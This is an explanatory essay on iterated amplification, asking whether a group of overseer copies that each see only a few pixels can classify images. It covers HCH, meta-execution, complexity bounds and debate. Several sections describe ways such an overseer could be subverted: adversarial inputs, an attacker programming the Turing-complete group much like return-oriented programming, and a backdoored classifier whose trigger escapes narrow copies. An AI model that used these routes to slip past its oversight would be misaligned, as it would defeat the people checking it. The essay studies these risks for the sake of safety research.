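# Can an overseer who sees only a few pixels at a time classify images? Universality in iterated amplification

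## What a low-bandwidth overseer is, and why image classification tests it

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system on tasks too large for any one person to perform or judge. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked on it at OpenAI, wanted a way to build systems that stay helpful and honest even when they become more capable than the people who train them. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of an AI system answer them, and combines the answers. A model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with the better model as an assistant.

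For security, Christiano added a severe restriction that each participant should read only very small inputs. For a picture, this means between six and twenty-four pixels. Image classification, the task of saying which category a picture belongs to, is therefore a hard case for the scheme, because people can recognise a cat at a glance from a whole photograph but not from six pixels. A large group of such participants could match a person at this task only by using a process quite unlike human vision.

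### Amplification, distillation and the ideal limit

Training a system requires a signal of how well it is doing. For many tasks, people supply this signal by doing the task themselves or grading attempts at it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a large computer network, which no single person can do or grade as a whole. But a person can split "defend a collection of servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. A person can also judge whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. Iterated amplification assumes only that a person can split a piece of the task into clear components and do the smallest pieces unaided.

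Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training procedure. Call the human expert H and the model X. H receives a question, puts a subquestion to X, reads the reply, puts another, and after a fixed number of rounds writes an answer. H and the copies of X together make up the amplified system, written Amplifyᴴ(X). Four processes then run side by side:

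- One process records H at work.
- Another trains a second model, H′, to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies, so that the human need not sit through every question.
- A third uses H′ and X to answer fresh questions.
- The last trains X on the resulting pairs of question and answer, so that X learns to give in one step what the team needed several steps to find. This is distillation.

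At first X answers at random, and the only answers worth copying are the ones H can give alone. Once X has learned those, H can use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns those answers too. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra (2018) compares the human to a chief executive, who gets far more done with a large team than alone.

One of the toy problems in the experiments is the simplest example of the loop. X is given a rule σ for shuffling up to 64 items and has to work out where item x ends up after k shuffles. The overseer only needs to halve the problem, using σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). X learned this task and four others like it, but a hand-written algorithm played the part of H in all five. Christiano and colleagues say that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

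The experiments also gave the overseer and the trained model different inputs. X took in the whole context of a problem, for example all the edges of a graph, while H′ worked only from questions and answers. With a picture, the same arrangement would let the trained network process every pixel at once. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to solve problems in its own way, perhaps with heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. The overseer's narrow view is still a serious constraint, because the network learns from the overseer's answers. If the overseer and the assistants cannot work out that a picture shows a cat, the network has no correct answer to imitate.

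Christiano sets the learning aside to ask what the method could achieve at best. He imagines a man called Hugh who can consult a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. Hugh is then consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studied how people break up tasks, starts from a finite version and reaches the same limit. A worker has 15 minutes and a fixed number of calls to other workers, and the number of calls then grows without bound. To compute 351 × 5019, the first worker asks one colleague for 300 × 5019 and another for 50 × 5019, then asks a third to add the two results and one more 5019. Each colleague can delegate in the same way.

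Nobody could run HCH, and Alex Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, warns that no system produced by the training procedure resembles it. The closest thing to it is the temporary team of copies during amplification. HCH is useful as an upper limit, because if unlimited copies of the overseer could not solve a task together, the model cannot learn to solve it through amplification.

### Why each copy reads so little

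Christiano wants every copy to behave corrigibly, by which he means that it cooperates with the person it is helping by being honest, forthcoming and willing to follow instructions. He is not much worried about a copy that misbehaves once in a million days by bad luck, since a large group is very unlikely to contain more than one such copy at a time. He worries more about attacks, his term for inputs that reliably make a copy stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Adding copies does not help against an attack, because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade the others too.

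*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (William Saunders, 2018) describes how a corrupted copy could try to pass an attack to other copies. An outsider might plant the attack in the original input, or a copy might go wrong by chance, which becomes more likely as the number of copies grows. Saunders's list of possible attacks includes misleading philosophical arguments, blackmail, and a human version of the adversarial example, an input altered to fool a classifier. An attack of this last kind could be contained in the pixels of an image.

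Saunders also named the two kinds of overseer that readers had been confusing. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and may read as much of the input as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a finite set, including both the original question and the replies to subquestions, and passes on everything else unread. Because the set is finite, people can test it for attacks before they rely on it.

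Christiano bases his argument that this could work on a measure of complexity. Suppose that the simplest attack on a single copy has complexity k_A, and that a group can break any question down into foundational questions of complexity k₀. If k₀ is smaller than k_A, the group can handle a dangerous input in pieces that are each too simple to be an attack. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on a single copy, and a group made of groups should be even harder to attack.

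He defines complexity by imagining a well-meaning person who produces questions at random. If µ(Q) is the probability that the person comes up with question Q, then k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so that common questions count as simple. Half the time, the person picks some larger question first and then picks one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it. A subquestion Q′ that could have come from many larger questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on therefore satisfies

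µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

Q′ is therefore simpler than its parent whenever the parent accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the total probability in that sum. With 16 subquestions to each question, 2N is 32, so each subquestion has to drop about five bits of information about where it came from. "Is this pixel darker than the one to its left?" should easily meet this condition, since almost any picture could lead to it. Christiano wrote that the formula could not be the right definition and that he expected someone to do better.

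### How small is small enough

Testing has to determine where the safe questions end, and Christiano estimated that limit from how many questions testers could write. A person who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce two million. He suspected that testers who deliberately look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does. On that assumption, two million deliberate attempts are equivalent to between 20 million and two billion random ones, a range that includes his figure of 100 million (10⁸). He would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful overseer.

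So he felt "pretty safe" with 10⁸ queries and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and was unsure where between them the attacks would begin. The lower figure rests on a rough calculation about a search he proposed but reported no results for, and no calculation supports the upper one.

Christiano's figures count random draws, and Saunders reads them as sizes for the permitted set. The two come to nearly the same thing, since at most 10⁸ different questions can each have a probability of one in 10⁸ or more. He then converts the sizes into things a person might look at:

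| What the copy reads | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary pixels in 4-bit grey (16 shades) | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

The pixel row is easy to check. Six pixels with 16 shades each can form 16⁶, or about 17 million, different patches, and a seventh pixel would raise the number to 268 million, past the limit. The row for English text is much rougher. Limiting ten words to 10⁸ possibilities allows an average of only about six plausible choices for each word, which looks too few.

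The lower limit may be less than six pixels, because the allowance has to cover everything the copy sees, including its instructions. If a copy might receive any of a thousand questions about its patch, about 10⁵ possibilities remain for the patch itself, which is enough for four pixels. On the other hand, the conversion assumes arbitrary pixels, and a set of common patches, such as flat areas and plain edges, could include some larger ones. Either way the view is tiny, since 24 pixels are about a quarter of one per cent of even a small picture of 100 by 100 pixels.

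### Passing on messages unread

A copy with such a narrow view can do little unless it can work with things it hasn't looked at. Ought uses the earlier multiplication example to explain how. When a worker writes "What is [300] * [5019]?", the brackets hide the numbers, and the next worker sees only "What is #1 * #2?", where #1 and #2 are pointers, labels that stand for the hidden contents. That worker can open a pointer to read the number, or pass it on in a new question ("Is #1 equal to 1?") without learning what it stands for. A worker can deal with a whole book in the same way, opening it a sentence at a time or handing the rest to someone else.

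Meta-execution is Christiano's scheme for running a whole agent on this principle. It stores all information in a tree of messages, each containing a little text and some pointers to other messages or to other copies. A copy can open another part of the tree, create a new copy, send a message and read the reply, or finish by writing an answer. Opening parts of the tree and sending messages use up a copy's budget, and a copy that asks for help must give the helper part of its own budget.

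In ordinary delegation, a worker reads the task to decide how to split it. Meta-execution delegates that decision to the group as well. The copies receive the question "What action should we take in context #1?" Expanding #1 gives something like "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3", and further expansion eventually gives single letters. Ought notes that if reading the full text would make a person malfunction, the group may avoid this by analysing the text piece by piece.

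A picture can take the same form. The top message might describe an image with a left half #1 and a right half #2. Each half would divide again, and in a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, fourteen divisions lead to a single pixel with its shade of grey. The visible part of a message also needs a size limit, because a copy could otherwise keep opening pointers until it saw the whole picture. Ought recommends a fixed finite size, so that the worker's whole way of responding is finite too.

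Saunders points out that if a person may see only inputs from a finite set, someone could show them every input and record each response in a lookup table. Replacing the person with that table would not change the system's behaviour. At 30 seconds an entry, a table for 10⁸ inputs would take one person about 400 working years, which is a large but possible job for an organisation. A table for 10³⁰ inputs could not be built in practice, though it would still be equivalent to the person in principle.

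When each person sees only six pixels, their eyesight adds nothing that a printed list would not, even if thousands of intelligent people work on the same photograph. Saunders says that anyone who doubts that an amplified lookup table could do a task should equally doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could. Any skill the system has must lie in how the table's entries call on one another and in the information stored behind the pointers.

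Christiano calls the reduced human an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion or so most common queries, and he first asks whether it remains universal. An overseer is universal if enough copies, working together, can reach any level of ability. According to Zhu, Christiano thinks that most people above some threshold of intelligence are universal and that chimpanzees are not. Christiano grants that a universal group will still fail at some problems for lack of knowledge, including problems that a single human can solve, so an overseer might be universal and still not know what a cat looks like.

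### The question, and three tests of an answer

The test is whether a group of copies of a sighted person, none of whom may see a whole photograph, can pick its category from a list as often as one person who looks at it. The photograph is of ordinary size, and the group can have any number of copies. Each copy may read only inputs from a permitted set, which contains between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ possible inputs. The group also may not show the photograph to an outsider and ask what he sees.

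Christiano thinks such an overseer can classify images, largely because of a game in which two debaters argue about a picture until they disagree about only a single pixel. Zhu is more cautious. He thinks images are harder to split up than Go, which is fairly easy because copies can search the tree of possible moves. But people have clear concepts for some visual features, and he expects the copies can work with those.

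The claim is only about accuracy. A group could match a person's score while reasoning in a way no person does and making different mistakes. Zhu says explicitly that one should not expect an amplified assistant to reason like its user or to find the same things obvious. Evidence that the group doesn't see as people do therefore doesn't count against the claim, and a system that copied human vision faithfully but read whole pictures wouldn't support it.

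Evidence on the question ranges from proofs to working software, and a result can answer one part of the question without answering the rest. It helps to check each result against three tests of sufficiency.

The test of computation is whether some arrangement of permitted steps gives the right category, regardless of where the arrangement comes from or how long it takes to run.

The test of knowledge is whether the group can obtain what such an arrangement needs, including a usable account of how cats differ from dogs. The overseer has this knowledge, but much of it may be tacit, so that the overseer can use it only by performing the whole task and cannot state it or split it up. Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, raised this problem with the example of translation, where a translator has to see the sentence. He suggests that such knowledge may lie in the connection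 weights of a large neural network, and that the network can then use it only when given the kind of input it learned from. For vision that input would be a picture, which the rules forbid. Christiano accepts that the group will lose abilities in this way and proposes that it learn from outside sources instead. Dai replies that learning from an outside human expert raises the same problem, because a lesson given in large pieces may corrupt the expert and then the learner, while one given in small pieces fails to convey much of the information.

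The test of safety and efficiency is whether the group can do all this without falling to an attack, and efficiently enough to compete with ordinary AI. The comparison here is with a network trained directly on labelled pictures, because Saunders interprets Christiano as promising only to match some known machine-learning method that lacks his safeguards. Distillation reduces the computation needed, since the group never has to work through the full tree for each picture. In the toy experiments of Christiano and colleagues, amplification took about twice as much computation per question as learning from correct answers, and somewhat more training steps. But those tasks had tidy decompositions, which pictures lack.

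There may also be a tradeoff between safety and competence. A commenter on Dai's essay suggested that overseers who see more could be generally competent but come to work against the user, while overseers limited to a very restricted set of queries could keep good intentions but lack competence. The commenter was uncertain whether any setting in between would provide enough of both.

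## Theory: what many small steps can compute, and what that leaves unproved

The test of computation is the easiest to pass, because a group of low-bandwidth copies can in principle run any computer program, including any image classifier. The argument comes from Eric Langlois. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and Langlois won $3,000 for arguing that such a group is so flexible that an attacker could program it. The flexibility that lets the group classify images is therefore also a reason to doubt that it is safe.

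### Why the group can run any program

A Turing machine is a simplified mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite table of rules, a tape of symbols that can grow as long as necessary, and a head that reads one square of the tape at a time. At each step, the machine looks up the rule for its current state and the symbol it has read, writes a symbol, and moves one square left or right. Any program that runs on an ordinary computer can run on a Turing machine, though more slowly. A system is Turing complete if it can imitate every Turing machine.

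Langlois suggested that one pointer in meta-execution could stand for the contents of the tape and another for the position of the head. A copy opens the pointers just far enough to read one symbol, then decides what to write and which way to move. Nobody can alter a message, so the copy writes a new one that describes the changed tape and reuses the unchanged parts of the old message. Another copy continues from there. The tree of messages stores the tape, and the lookup table that could replace the overseer holds the machine's rules. No copy has to read more than a symbol, a state and a few labels, however long the tape grows.

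So someone could build a group that runs any program, but not every group can. A group whose copies always answer "yes", for example, can compute nothing of interest.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, proved a related result in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). "Weak" means that the copies have no pointers and must write out whatever they pass on. Hubinger showed that, if the assistants answer perfectly, such copies can still solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in time exponential in the length of the problem. One way to prove this is to have the copies ask questions such as "Which symbol is in square *i* at time *t*?" The answer depends on only a few facts about the moment before, so a copy asks about those, and so on back to the start of the program.

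Without pointers, this method breaks the stricter size limit when programs are long. If a program takes four billion steps, a question about one of them needs a 32-bit number to identify the step. There are more than four billion such numbers, but the limit allows only 10⁸ possible inputs. Pointers let a copy pass the number on without reading it, or have other copies work on it a few digits at a time.

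### How many calls a picture would take

Turing completeness leaves open how long the program would take. The count below is a fresh calculation and comes from neither Langlois nor Christiano.

A linear classifier is about the simplest image classifier. For each category, it has one weight per pixel. It multiplies each pixel's shade by its weight, adds up the results, and chooses the category with the highest total. Suppose the images are 28 by 28 pixels, as in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Suppose also that each pixel has one of 16 shades of grey, and that there are ten categories and eight-bit weights. With 784 pixels and ten categories, the group needs 7,840 weights and 7,840 multiplications.

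Multiplying a four-bit shade by an eight-bit weight gives a result of at most 12 bits. The total for a category stays below three million, so it fits into 24 bits, or three chunks of eight. The copies can add these chunks by ordinary column addition. For each chunk, one copy reads eight bits of the running total, eight bits of the new product and the carry from the previous chunk, so adding one product takes three calls. At the end, the copies compare the ten totals, again a chunk at a time.

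| What a copy has to do | Possible inputs | Calls per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply a shade by a weight | 4,096 | 7,840 |
| Add two eight-bit chunks and a carry | 131,072 | 23,520 |
| Compare two eight-bit chunks, given the result so far | 196,608 | 27 |
| Total | 331,776 | 31,387 |

The possible inputs total about a three-hundredth of the 10⁸ limit. At 30 seconds an entry, one person could write the whole lookup table in about 16 months. Classifying one picture by hand at the same speed would take about 260 hours. This estimate leaves out the calls for finding pixels and weights in the tree, which would add a few more calls to each multiplication.

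A linear classifier can do fairly well on digits but does badly on photographs. A better comparison is ResNet-50, a widely used deep network from 2015, which performs roughly four billion multiplications and additions on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. If engineers round its weights and intermediate results to eight bits, each product takes one call to multiply and four to add, because the totals are longer than before. One picture then takes about 20 billion calls. People working at 30 seconds a call would need some 80,000 working years. A computer that looked up ten million answers a second would need a little over half an hour, while a graphics processor does the same job in a small fraction of a second.

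Christiano illustrated how budgets might work in meta-execution by giving the first copy 10⁹ operations. That would be enough to run the linear classifier about 30,000 times, but only a twentieth of what ResNet-50 needs for one run.

Distillation could remove most of this computation. The trained model might learn to give the total for a whole block of pixels in one step, so the group would seldom have to do single multiplications. This depends on the model learning those intermediate answers accurately, because small errors in the early layers of a deep network can lead to a wrong label.

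### What the copies contribute

This calculation doesn't depend on what the copies know about digits, so copies who had never seen a seven would give the same answers. All the knowledge is in the weights, which someone has to supply.

The same thing happens with Dai's example of translation. One participant in the discussion could think of only one way for the group to match a good translation program, which was to imitate it at a very low level. Each person would then be a "human transistor" and would not use what they knew about the meanings of words. Similarly, an overseer multiplying shades by weights would not use their ability to recognise cats.

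The claim about amplification under test concerns accuracy, so a group like this would satisfy it by classifying photographs correctly, even if the group were only a slow computer. But a computer needs a program. If an outsider supplies the weights, the outsider has done the part of the task that needed knowledge. If the group is to obtain them itself, for example from labelled pictures, it must also search for good weights in small steps and then decide whether to trust the result.

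### Running programs that nobody understands

Langlois accepted that narrow inputs protect individual copies, but worried about what the copies could do together. If the group is Turing complete, some input could make it carry out any computation an attacker chooses, even though every copy behaves well. He compared this to return-oriented programming, in which attackers who cannot add their own code to a program chain together harmless fragments of its existing code to do what they want. In a large group, a copy that honestly answers a small question could serve as one of these fragments.

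Designers cannot easily rule this out. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue by Gwern Branwen, lists systems that turned out to be Turing complete unintentionally. Branwen concludes that almost any sufficiently complex system may be Turing complete unless its builders take great care, and that serious security problems often follow. Langlois expected the same of any group useful for answering general questions. He thought a cap on resources would not help, because an attacker could still run any program that fits under it.

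How much this matters for photographs depends on what the group does with the pixels. In the linear classifier above, the copies only multiply and add pixel values and never treat them as instructions, so a malicious picture can at worst cause a wrong label. A group that has to work out for itself how to examine a picture is more exposed, because it might read the writing on a sign in the photograph or let one finding determine what it asks next. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels in 16 shades contains 40,000 bits, which is enough to hold a short program.

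Saunders strengthened the argument. He suggested that people might have to accept that the group is Turing complete and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or rarely work. But if each copy sees very little, the group may find it harder to notice and avoid those inputs, so limiting what each copy sees could make each one safer but the whole system less safe. Suppose someone has tampered with the weights of ResNet-50 so that it labels any picture with a small white square in the corner as a cat. A person who saw a whole picture of a lorry would at least notice that this label was wrong, but a copy that is multiplying 37 by 112 can't.

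Christiano nearly conceded the point a year later. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he wrote that a team might behave badly in unusual situations even if none of its members ever received an unusual input, and that further security measures might be needed.

Christiano had already described two ways in which a group of cooperative copies could become uncooperative without an outside attacker. One is that some habits or ideas spread through a large group better than others, and those that spread best may turn the group towards goals other than the user's. The other is that harmless steps can add up to something harmful. A copy might ask what the user wants, receive a description of the user's values, and then ask which action would be best according to that description. Each question is reasonable, but the group is now optimising for a description that may be wrong. Christiano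 thought the members of the group would need to understand which kinds of optimisation cause such trouble, and he counted on further research to identify them.

The group pursues a goal in this way when it looks for the weights, but not when it uses fixed weights to classify a photograph. To find the weights, it has to search through many possible programs for one that gives the right labels, and the program it picks may have other properties that nobody was looking for.

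### Whether smaller questions are also simpler

Christiano's defence against attacks works only if subquestions are simpler than the questions they come from. He counts one question as simpler than another if a well-meaning person asking at random is more likely to ask it. If each question has N subquestions, his formula guarantees that each subquestion's probability is at least 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the larger questions that could have led to it.

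Suppose N is 16, so 2N is 32, and a subquestion could have come from any of 1,000 equally likely larger questions. The subquestion is then at least 1,000/32, or about 31, times as probable as any one of them, which makes it about five bits simpler. If it could have come from only ten, the formula guarantees only 10/32 of the probability of each larger question, so the subquestion might be the more complex of the two. The break-even point is 32 larger questions, or 2^5, which is why the requirement is to drop five bits.

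"What is 11 times 37?" easily counts as a simple question, since it could come up in an enormous number of pictures. Questions near the top of the tree are less clearly simple. A copy that has to decide whether pointed ears, whiskers and a striped tail indicate a cat has learned a good deal about the original picture. Such a question may still count as simple, because people might well ask it for other reasons, and Christiano's measure takes that into account.

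Christiano also extended the measure to a source that produces questions at random. If the source produces Q with probability η(Q), its complexity is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)). This is roughly the logarithm of the number of questions that must be drawn from µ to get one that could pass for a question from the source. A more varied source makes the condition easier to meet, because each subquestion could then come from more parent questions.

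He suspected that a better definition than his would require the network linking questions to subquestions to be a small set expander, meaning that any small set of questions has links to many questions outside the set. A small group of subquestions then could not keep arising from the same few parent questions.

Langlois's argument raises a problem that a better formula would not solve. Christiano hoped to build groups out of groups until even the simplest attack was too complex for anyone to find. But if a group will run any program it finds in its input, the simplest attack on it is hardly more complex than the shortest harmful program plus whatever gets the group to run it. Adding layers of copies does not lengthen that program, so it helps only if the added copies learn to recognise and refuse the program.

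### A small core for reasoning

Some questions are too simple to break down further, and Christiano called these foundational questions a possible "core" for reasoning. If an overseer who can answer only these questions is still universal, then a lookup table of the answers, used often enough, can produce behaviour of any sophistication. He pointed out that if people are universal, some core must exist, because the set of all questions a person could put into words in a lifetime would be one. Finding a small core is much harder, and he thought it would take a better understanding of intelligence.

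With some extra entries for moving around the tree and choosing what to do next, a table like the arithmetic one above could run any program, which would make it Turing complete. But it could not determine which programs were worth running or whether to trust their output, as a core for reasoning would have to.

Christiano expected the core to be closer to a description of how people go about answering deep questions, such as which theory of rational decision is correct, than to a set of answers. He thought that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the theory of reasoning, was most likely to contribute by finding such a core. If amplification works well, he thought it about equally likely to use an explicit core that people understand or a messy one learned from human behaviour. An explicit core would be much easier to analyse and check. With a messy core, people would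 rely on a table of answers to classify images without knowing why those answers are enough to recognise a cat.

### Knowing what the classifier knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define exactly what a universal overseer would have to achieve. He proposed that the overseer should know everything that the computation it oversees "believes". He called this property ascription universality and described the definition as preliminary.

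Let A be the overseer, for example a group of copies, and let C be the computation. We can find out what A believes by asking. C may be unable to answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable method of attributing beliefs to it based on its behaviour. If a chess program always avoids a certain line of play, we can say it believes the line loses. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, we can say it knows the number is prime. The method must not do the hard work itself. For example, we can't credit a program that always prints "yes" with a proof of whatever theorem it says "yes" to.

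He then needed to say when A is better informed than C. It would be too much to require A's estimate to be closer to the truth on every question, because learning a true fact can move an estimate the wrong way. Someone who learns that the animal in a photograph has pointed ears may become less confident that it is a dog, even if it is one. Christiano therefore brought in an observer. Write 𝔼 for the observer's expectations, 𝔼₁ for A's and 𝔼₂ for C's. A dominates C, from the observer's point of view, if for every bounded quantity X and every suitable piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

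𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)].

In plain terms, whatever the observer learns about A's and C's beliefs, the observer's best guess about X is the same as their best guess about A's opinion of X. If A puts the chance of a dog at 90% and C puts it at 20%, the observer also puts it at 90%. A is universal if it dominates every computation C when given resources that depend on C's complexity. Christiano wanted A to need only slightly more computing power than C.

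One of his examples is an image classifier. C takes a collection of labelled pictures, searches through simple programs for one that predicts the labels well, and runs that program on a new picture. The program might respond to a particular curve that is common in pictures of dogs. Its success on past pictures is a reason to believe what it implies about the new one, including that the curve is present. A must therefore know this too, and cannot ignore the program's methods just because they are unfamiliar.

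A group that worked through ResNet-50's multiplications would get every label right but still fall short of this standard. It would know that the answer was "dog" but not know about the curve or any tampering with the weights. The claim about accuracy can therefore be true of a group that isn't universal in Christiano's sense. The definition is meant for a separate question, whether it is safe to rely on such a group. For example, if C proposed a computer design with a working backdoor, a universal A would know about it.

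Christiano sketched how a group might acquire such knowledge. If C reasons from stated rules, the group can follow the same reasoning, check that the rules account for the labelled examples, and conclude that they are probably true. A more alien program is harder to understand. He imagined one that forecasts the stock market by finding a matrix, a table of numbers, and reading a single entry. The other entries also contain information about the world, but only someone who knows which facts they stand for can use it. The group would have to look for a translation between the numbers and the facts, and prefer one that explains both the structure of the matrix and the success of the forecasts. For an image network, the group would have to discover that some internal number tracks whether an ear is present. Christiano hoped that finding the translation would not be much harder than finding the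 program, but he called the discussion "pretty speculative" and remained worried about programs that simply work.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, work on a related problem. They try to estimate how a network behaves by analysing its internal workings, without assuming that it will behave on new inputs as it did on tested ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that the centre still learns important lessons from each new type of network and has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" explanations it is looking for.

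### Objections to the definition

One commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* said that a system's outputs do not determine its beliefs, just as they do not determine its preferences, so its beliefs depend partly on who interprets it. Christiano's definition does not need a single correct interpretation, because it requires A to do at least as well as C under every reasonable one. The difficulty is then deciding what counts as "reasonable", which he acknowledged was the least precise part of the definition.

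Hubinger noticed a gap in the definition that matters for trained networks. A training process could find a harmful strategy and then store only the resulting responses in a lookup table. Nobody would say that a lookup table has beliefs, so an overseer could meet the definition without discovering where the responses came from. He concluded that the overseer must know everything the training process knows, including what the finished network does not retain.

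The equation also fails if the observer knows any fact that A doesn't, such as a random number the observer has just thought of. The commenter who raised this problem suggested a weaker condition: after hearing A's opinion of X, the observer would learn nothing more about X from A's other beliefs. Christiano answered with a counterexample. Suppose A can tell whether a photograph matches pattern 0 and whether it matches pattern 1, but the observer can tell neither. Only the observer knows which pattern indicates a cat. If A reports only how likely the photograph is to show a cat, the observer can still learn a lot by asking about the two patterns, so the weaker condition fails too.

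A low-bandwidth overseer is in much the same position as A. People have visual knowledge that they can use only when they look at a whole picture, and the size limit prevents them from doing so. The group therefore cannot be universal by the standard of a person with normal sight, who knows things that the group does not. Christiano proposed judging the group from an equally limited point of view and then arguing that this is good enough for safety. He admitted that this is subtle and risks assuming what it is supposed to prove, but he thought it was "probably OK".

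A commenter replied that people would normally have no reason to trust a point of view less informed than their own. Christiano answered with an analogy in which someone shows you that you would expect good results from an AI if you knew little chemistry. He thought this should reassure you on the whole, although the AI might still cause a chemical accident that a chemist would have foreseen. The analogy is less reassuring for image classification, because the missing knowledge is of what things look like, and the whole task depends on it. Christiano regarded the need for such arguments as a fault in the definition, and expected to change it before anyone built a system that relied on it.

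## A game that reduces "it is a cat" to one pixel

Christiano expected a low-bandwidth group to recognise a cat largely because he had tried something similar by hand. Geoffrey Irving, then a colleague at OpenAI, had been thinking about debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. Christiano played three rounds of a version in which two debaters tried to convince a judge of what a picture showed. They backed each claim with simpler ones, and the judge could look at a pixel only if the debaters disagreed about it.

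Christiano described the three rounds in a discussion of *Universality and security amplification*, his post proposing the impoverished overseer, and Saunders quotes the passage in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. Christiano believed that the honest debater could "quite easily win this game". The passage doesn't give scores or describe the pictures, so the rounds are weak evidence on their own. His case depends more on the argument that leads from the game to amplification.

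### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the procedure for tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents receive a question and take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and the agents learn by playing against copies of themselves. If a debater can usually expose an opponent's lie, telling the truth should become the best way to win, even though the judge checks very few statements.

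OpenAI tested this with images. The full image represented more information than a person could take in, and each revealed pixel represented a single point in a discussion. The experiment on handwritten digits used a trained judge.

Although the judge sees at most one pixel, the judge can learn about others from the debaters' statements. Suppose Alice is the honest debater and Bob the dishonest one. Irving and colleagues point out that Alice can tell the judge a pixel's colour. If Bob knows the statement is false, he can reveal the pixel and win, so by leaving it hidden he admits that she is right. The number of pixels the judge can learn about in this way is limited only by the length of the debate and the judge's ability to follow it.

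### One round from start to finish

A photograph shows a dark cat on a pale sofa. It has 1,024 by 1,024 pixels (2²⁰ in all), each with one of 16 shades from 0 (black) to 15 (white). Alice says that it is a cat, and Bob has to argue that it is a dog. Christiano's own example stops at two lines that meet at 60 degrees, so the coordinates and shades below are made up to continue it down to one pixel.

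| Alice's claim | Bob's reply | What the judge must know |
|---|---|---|
| It is a cat, because it has pointed ears. | The ears are rounded. | Pointed ears make a cat more likely. |
| Two straight lines form the outline of the left ear and meet at about 60 degrees. | The outline is a smooth curve. | A pointed ear has a sharp corner at the top, and a rounded one doesn't. |
| The lines meet at column 300, row 200, and reach columns 240 and 360 at row 304. The ear between them is dark and the sofa around it is pale. | The ear starts at row 230, and everything above that is sofa. | An outline is where the shade changes, so the two accounts differ between rows 200 and 230. |
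| The pixel at column 300, row 210 has shade 3. | It has shade 13. | How to read a shade. |

The judge looks at the pixel, finds shade 3, and rules for Alice.

Alice has to choose a pixel where a pointed ear and a rounded ear would look different. The middle of the ear at row 290 is dark in both accounts, so checking it would not settle the disagreement. She can find a suitable pixel quickly because she sees the whole picture.

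The dark pixel alone is also very weak evidence of a cat, since it could be a stain on the sofa. It decides the round only because Bob accepted every step that led to it and then gave a false shade. He could have done better by agreeing that the ears are pointed and saying that the animal is an Alsatian. The judge can't tell from any pixel whether pointed ears are good evidence of a cat, and has to know that some dogs have them too. Alice would then have to turn to another feature, such as the shape of the pupils.

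A low-bandwidth judge could probably read what this round requires. The first claim has nine words, and the limit of 10⁸ possible inputs allows about ten words of typical English. The longer claims would have to be split among several copies of the judge, with pointers replacing the coordinates. The last claim fits even without pointers, because 2²⁰ positions and 16 shades make about 17 million combinations, which is below the limit. The judge's knowledge of ears is harder to divide, and in Christiano's rounds the judge was presumably a person who already had it.

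### One path or the whole tree

Alice's claims belong to a tree, with "it is a cat" at the top, features such as ears below it, then lines and regions, and single pixels at the bottom. A debate moves down the tree. Christiano suggested that amplification could work up it, from the pixels to the category. He thought the game "pretty strongly suggests that amplification will be able to classify the image".

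But a debate needs only one path through the tree. Beth Barnes, who researched debate, explained why on the podcast AXRP (2021). One debater has a tree in mind, and the other moves down it looking for a leaf with a flaw. If a determined opponent ends up at a leaf without a flaw, the judge can be confident about the whole tree after seeing one path.

Suppose the question is how many of a photograph's 2²⁰ pixels are dark. Alice says 400,000, and Bob says the true number is lower. Alice then has to give counts for the left and right halves that add up to her total. If her total is too high, at least one of these counts must be too high as well, so Bob picks that half and Alice divides it again. Twenty halvings leave a single pixel, which is the only one the judge has to look at. At 30 seconds a step, this takes ten minutes.

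A group that has to find the number itself must read all 1,048,576 pixels and add up the results in pairs, which takes about 2.1 million calls. At the same speed, that would take one person more than eight years of work.

When counting, the group at least knows exactly what to do with every pixel, but to find an ear, it first has to work out where to look. Alice could say "column 300, row 200" because she had seen the cat. If a group considered every pixel as the possible tip of an ear, in ten sizes and twelve orientations, it would have about 126 million candidates. Many would be real corners of cushions or picture frames, so the group would also have to decide which corners were ears.

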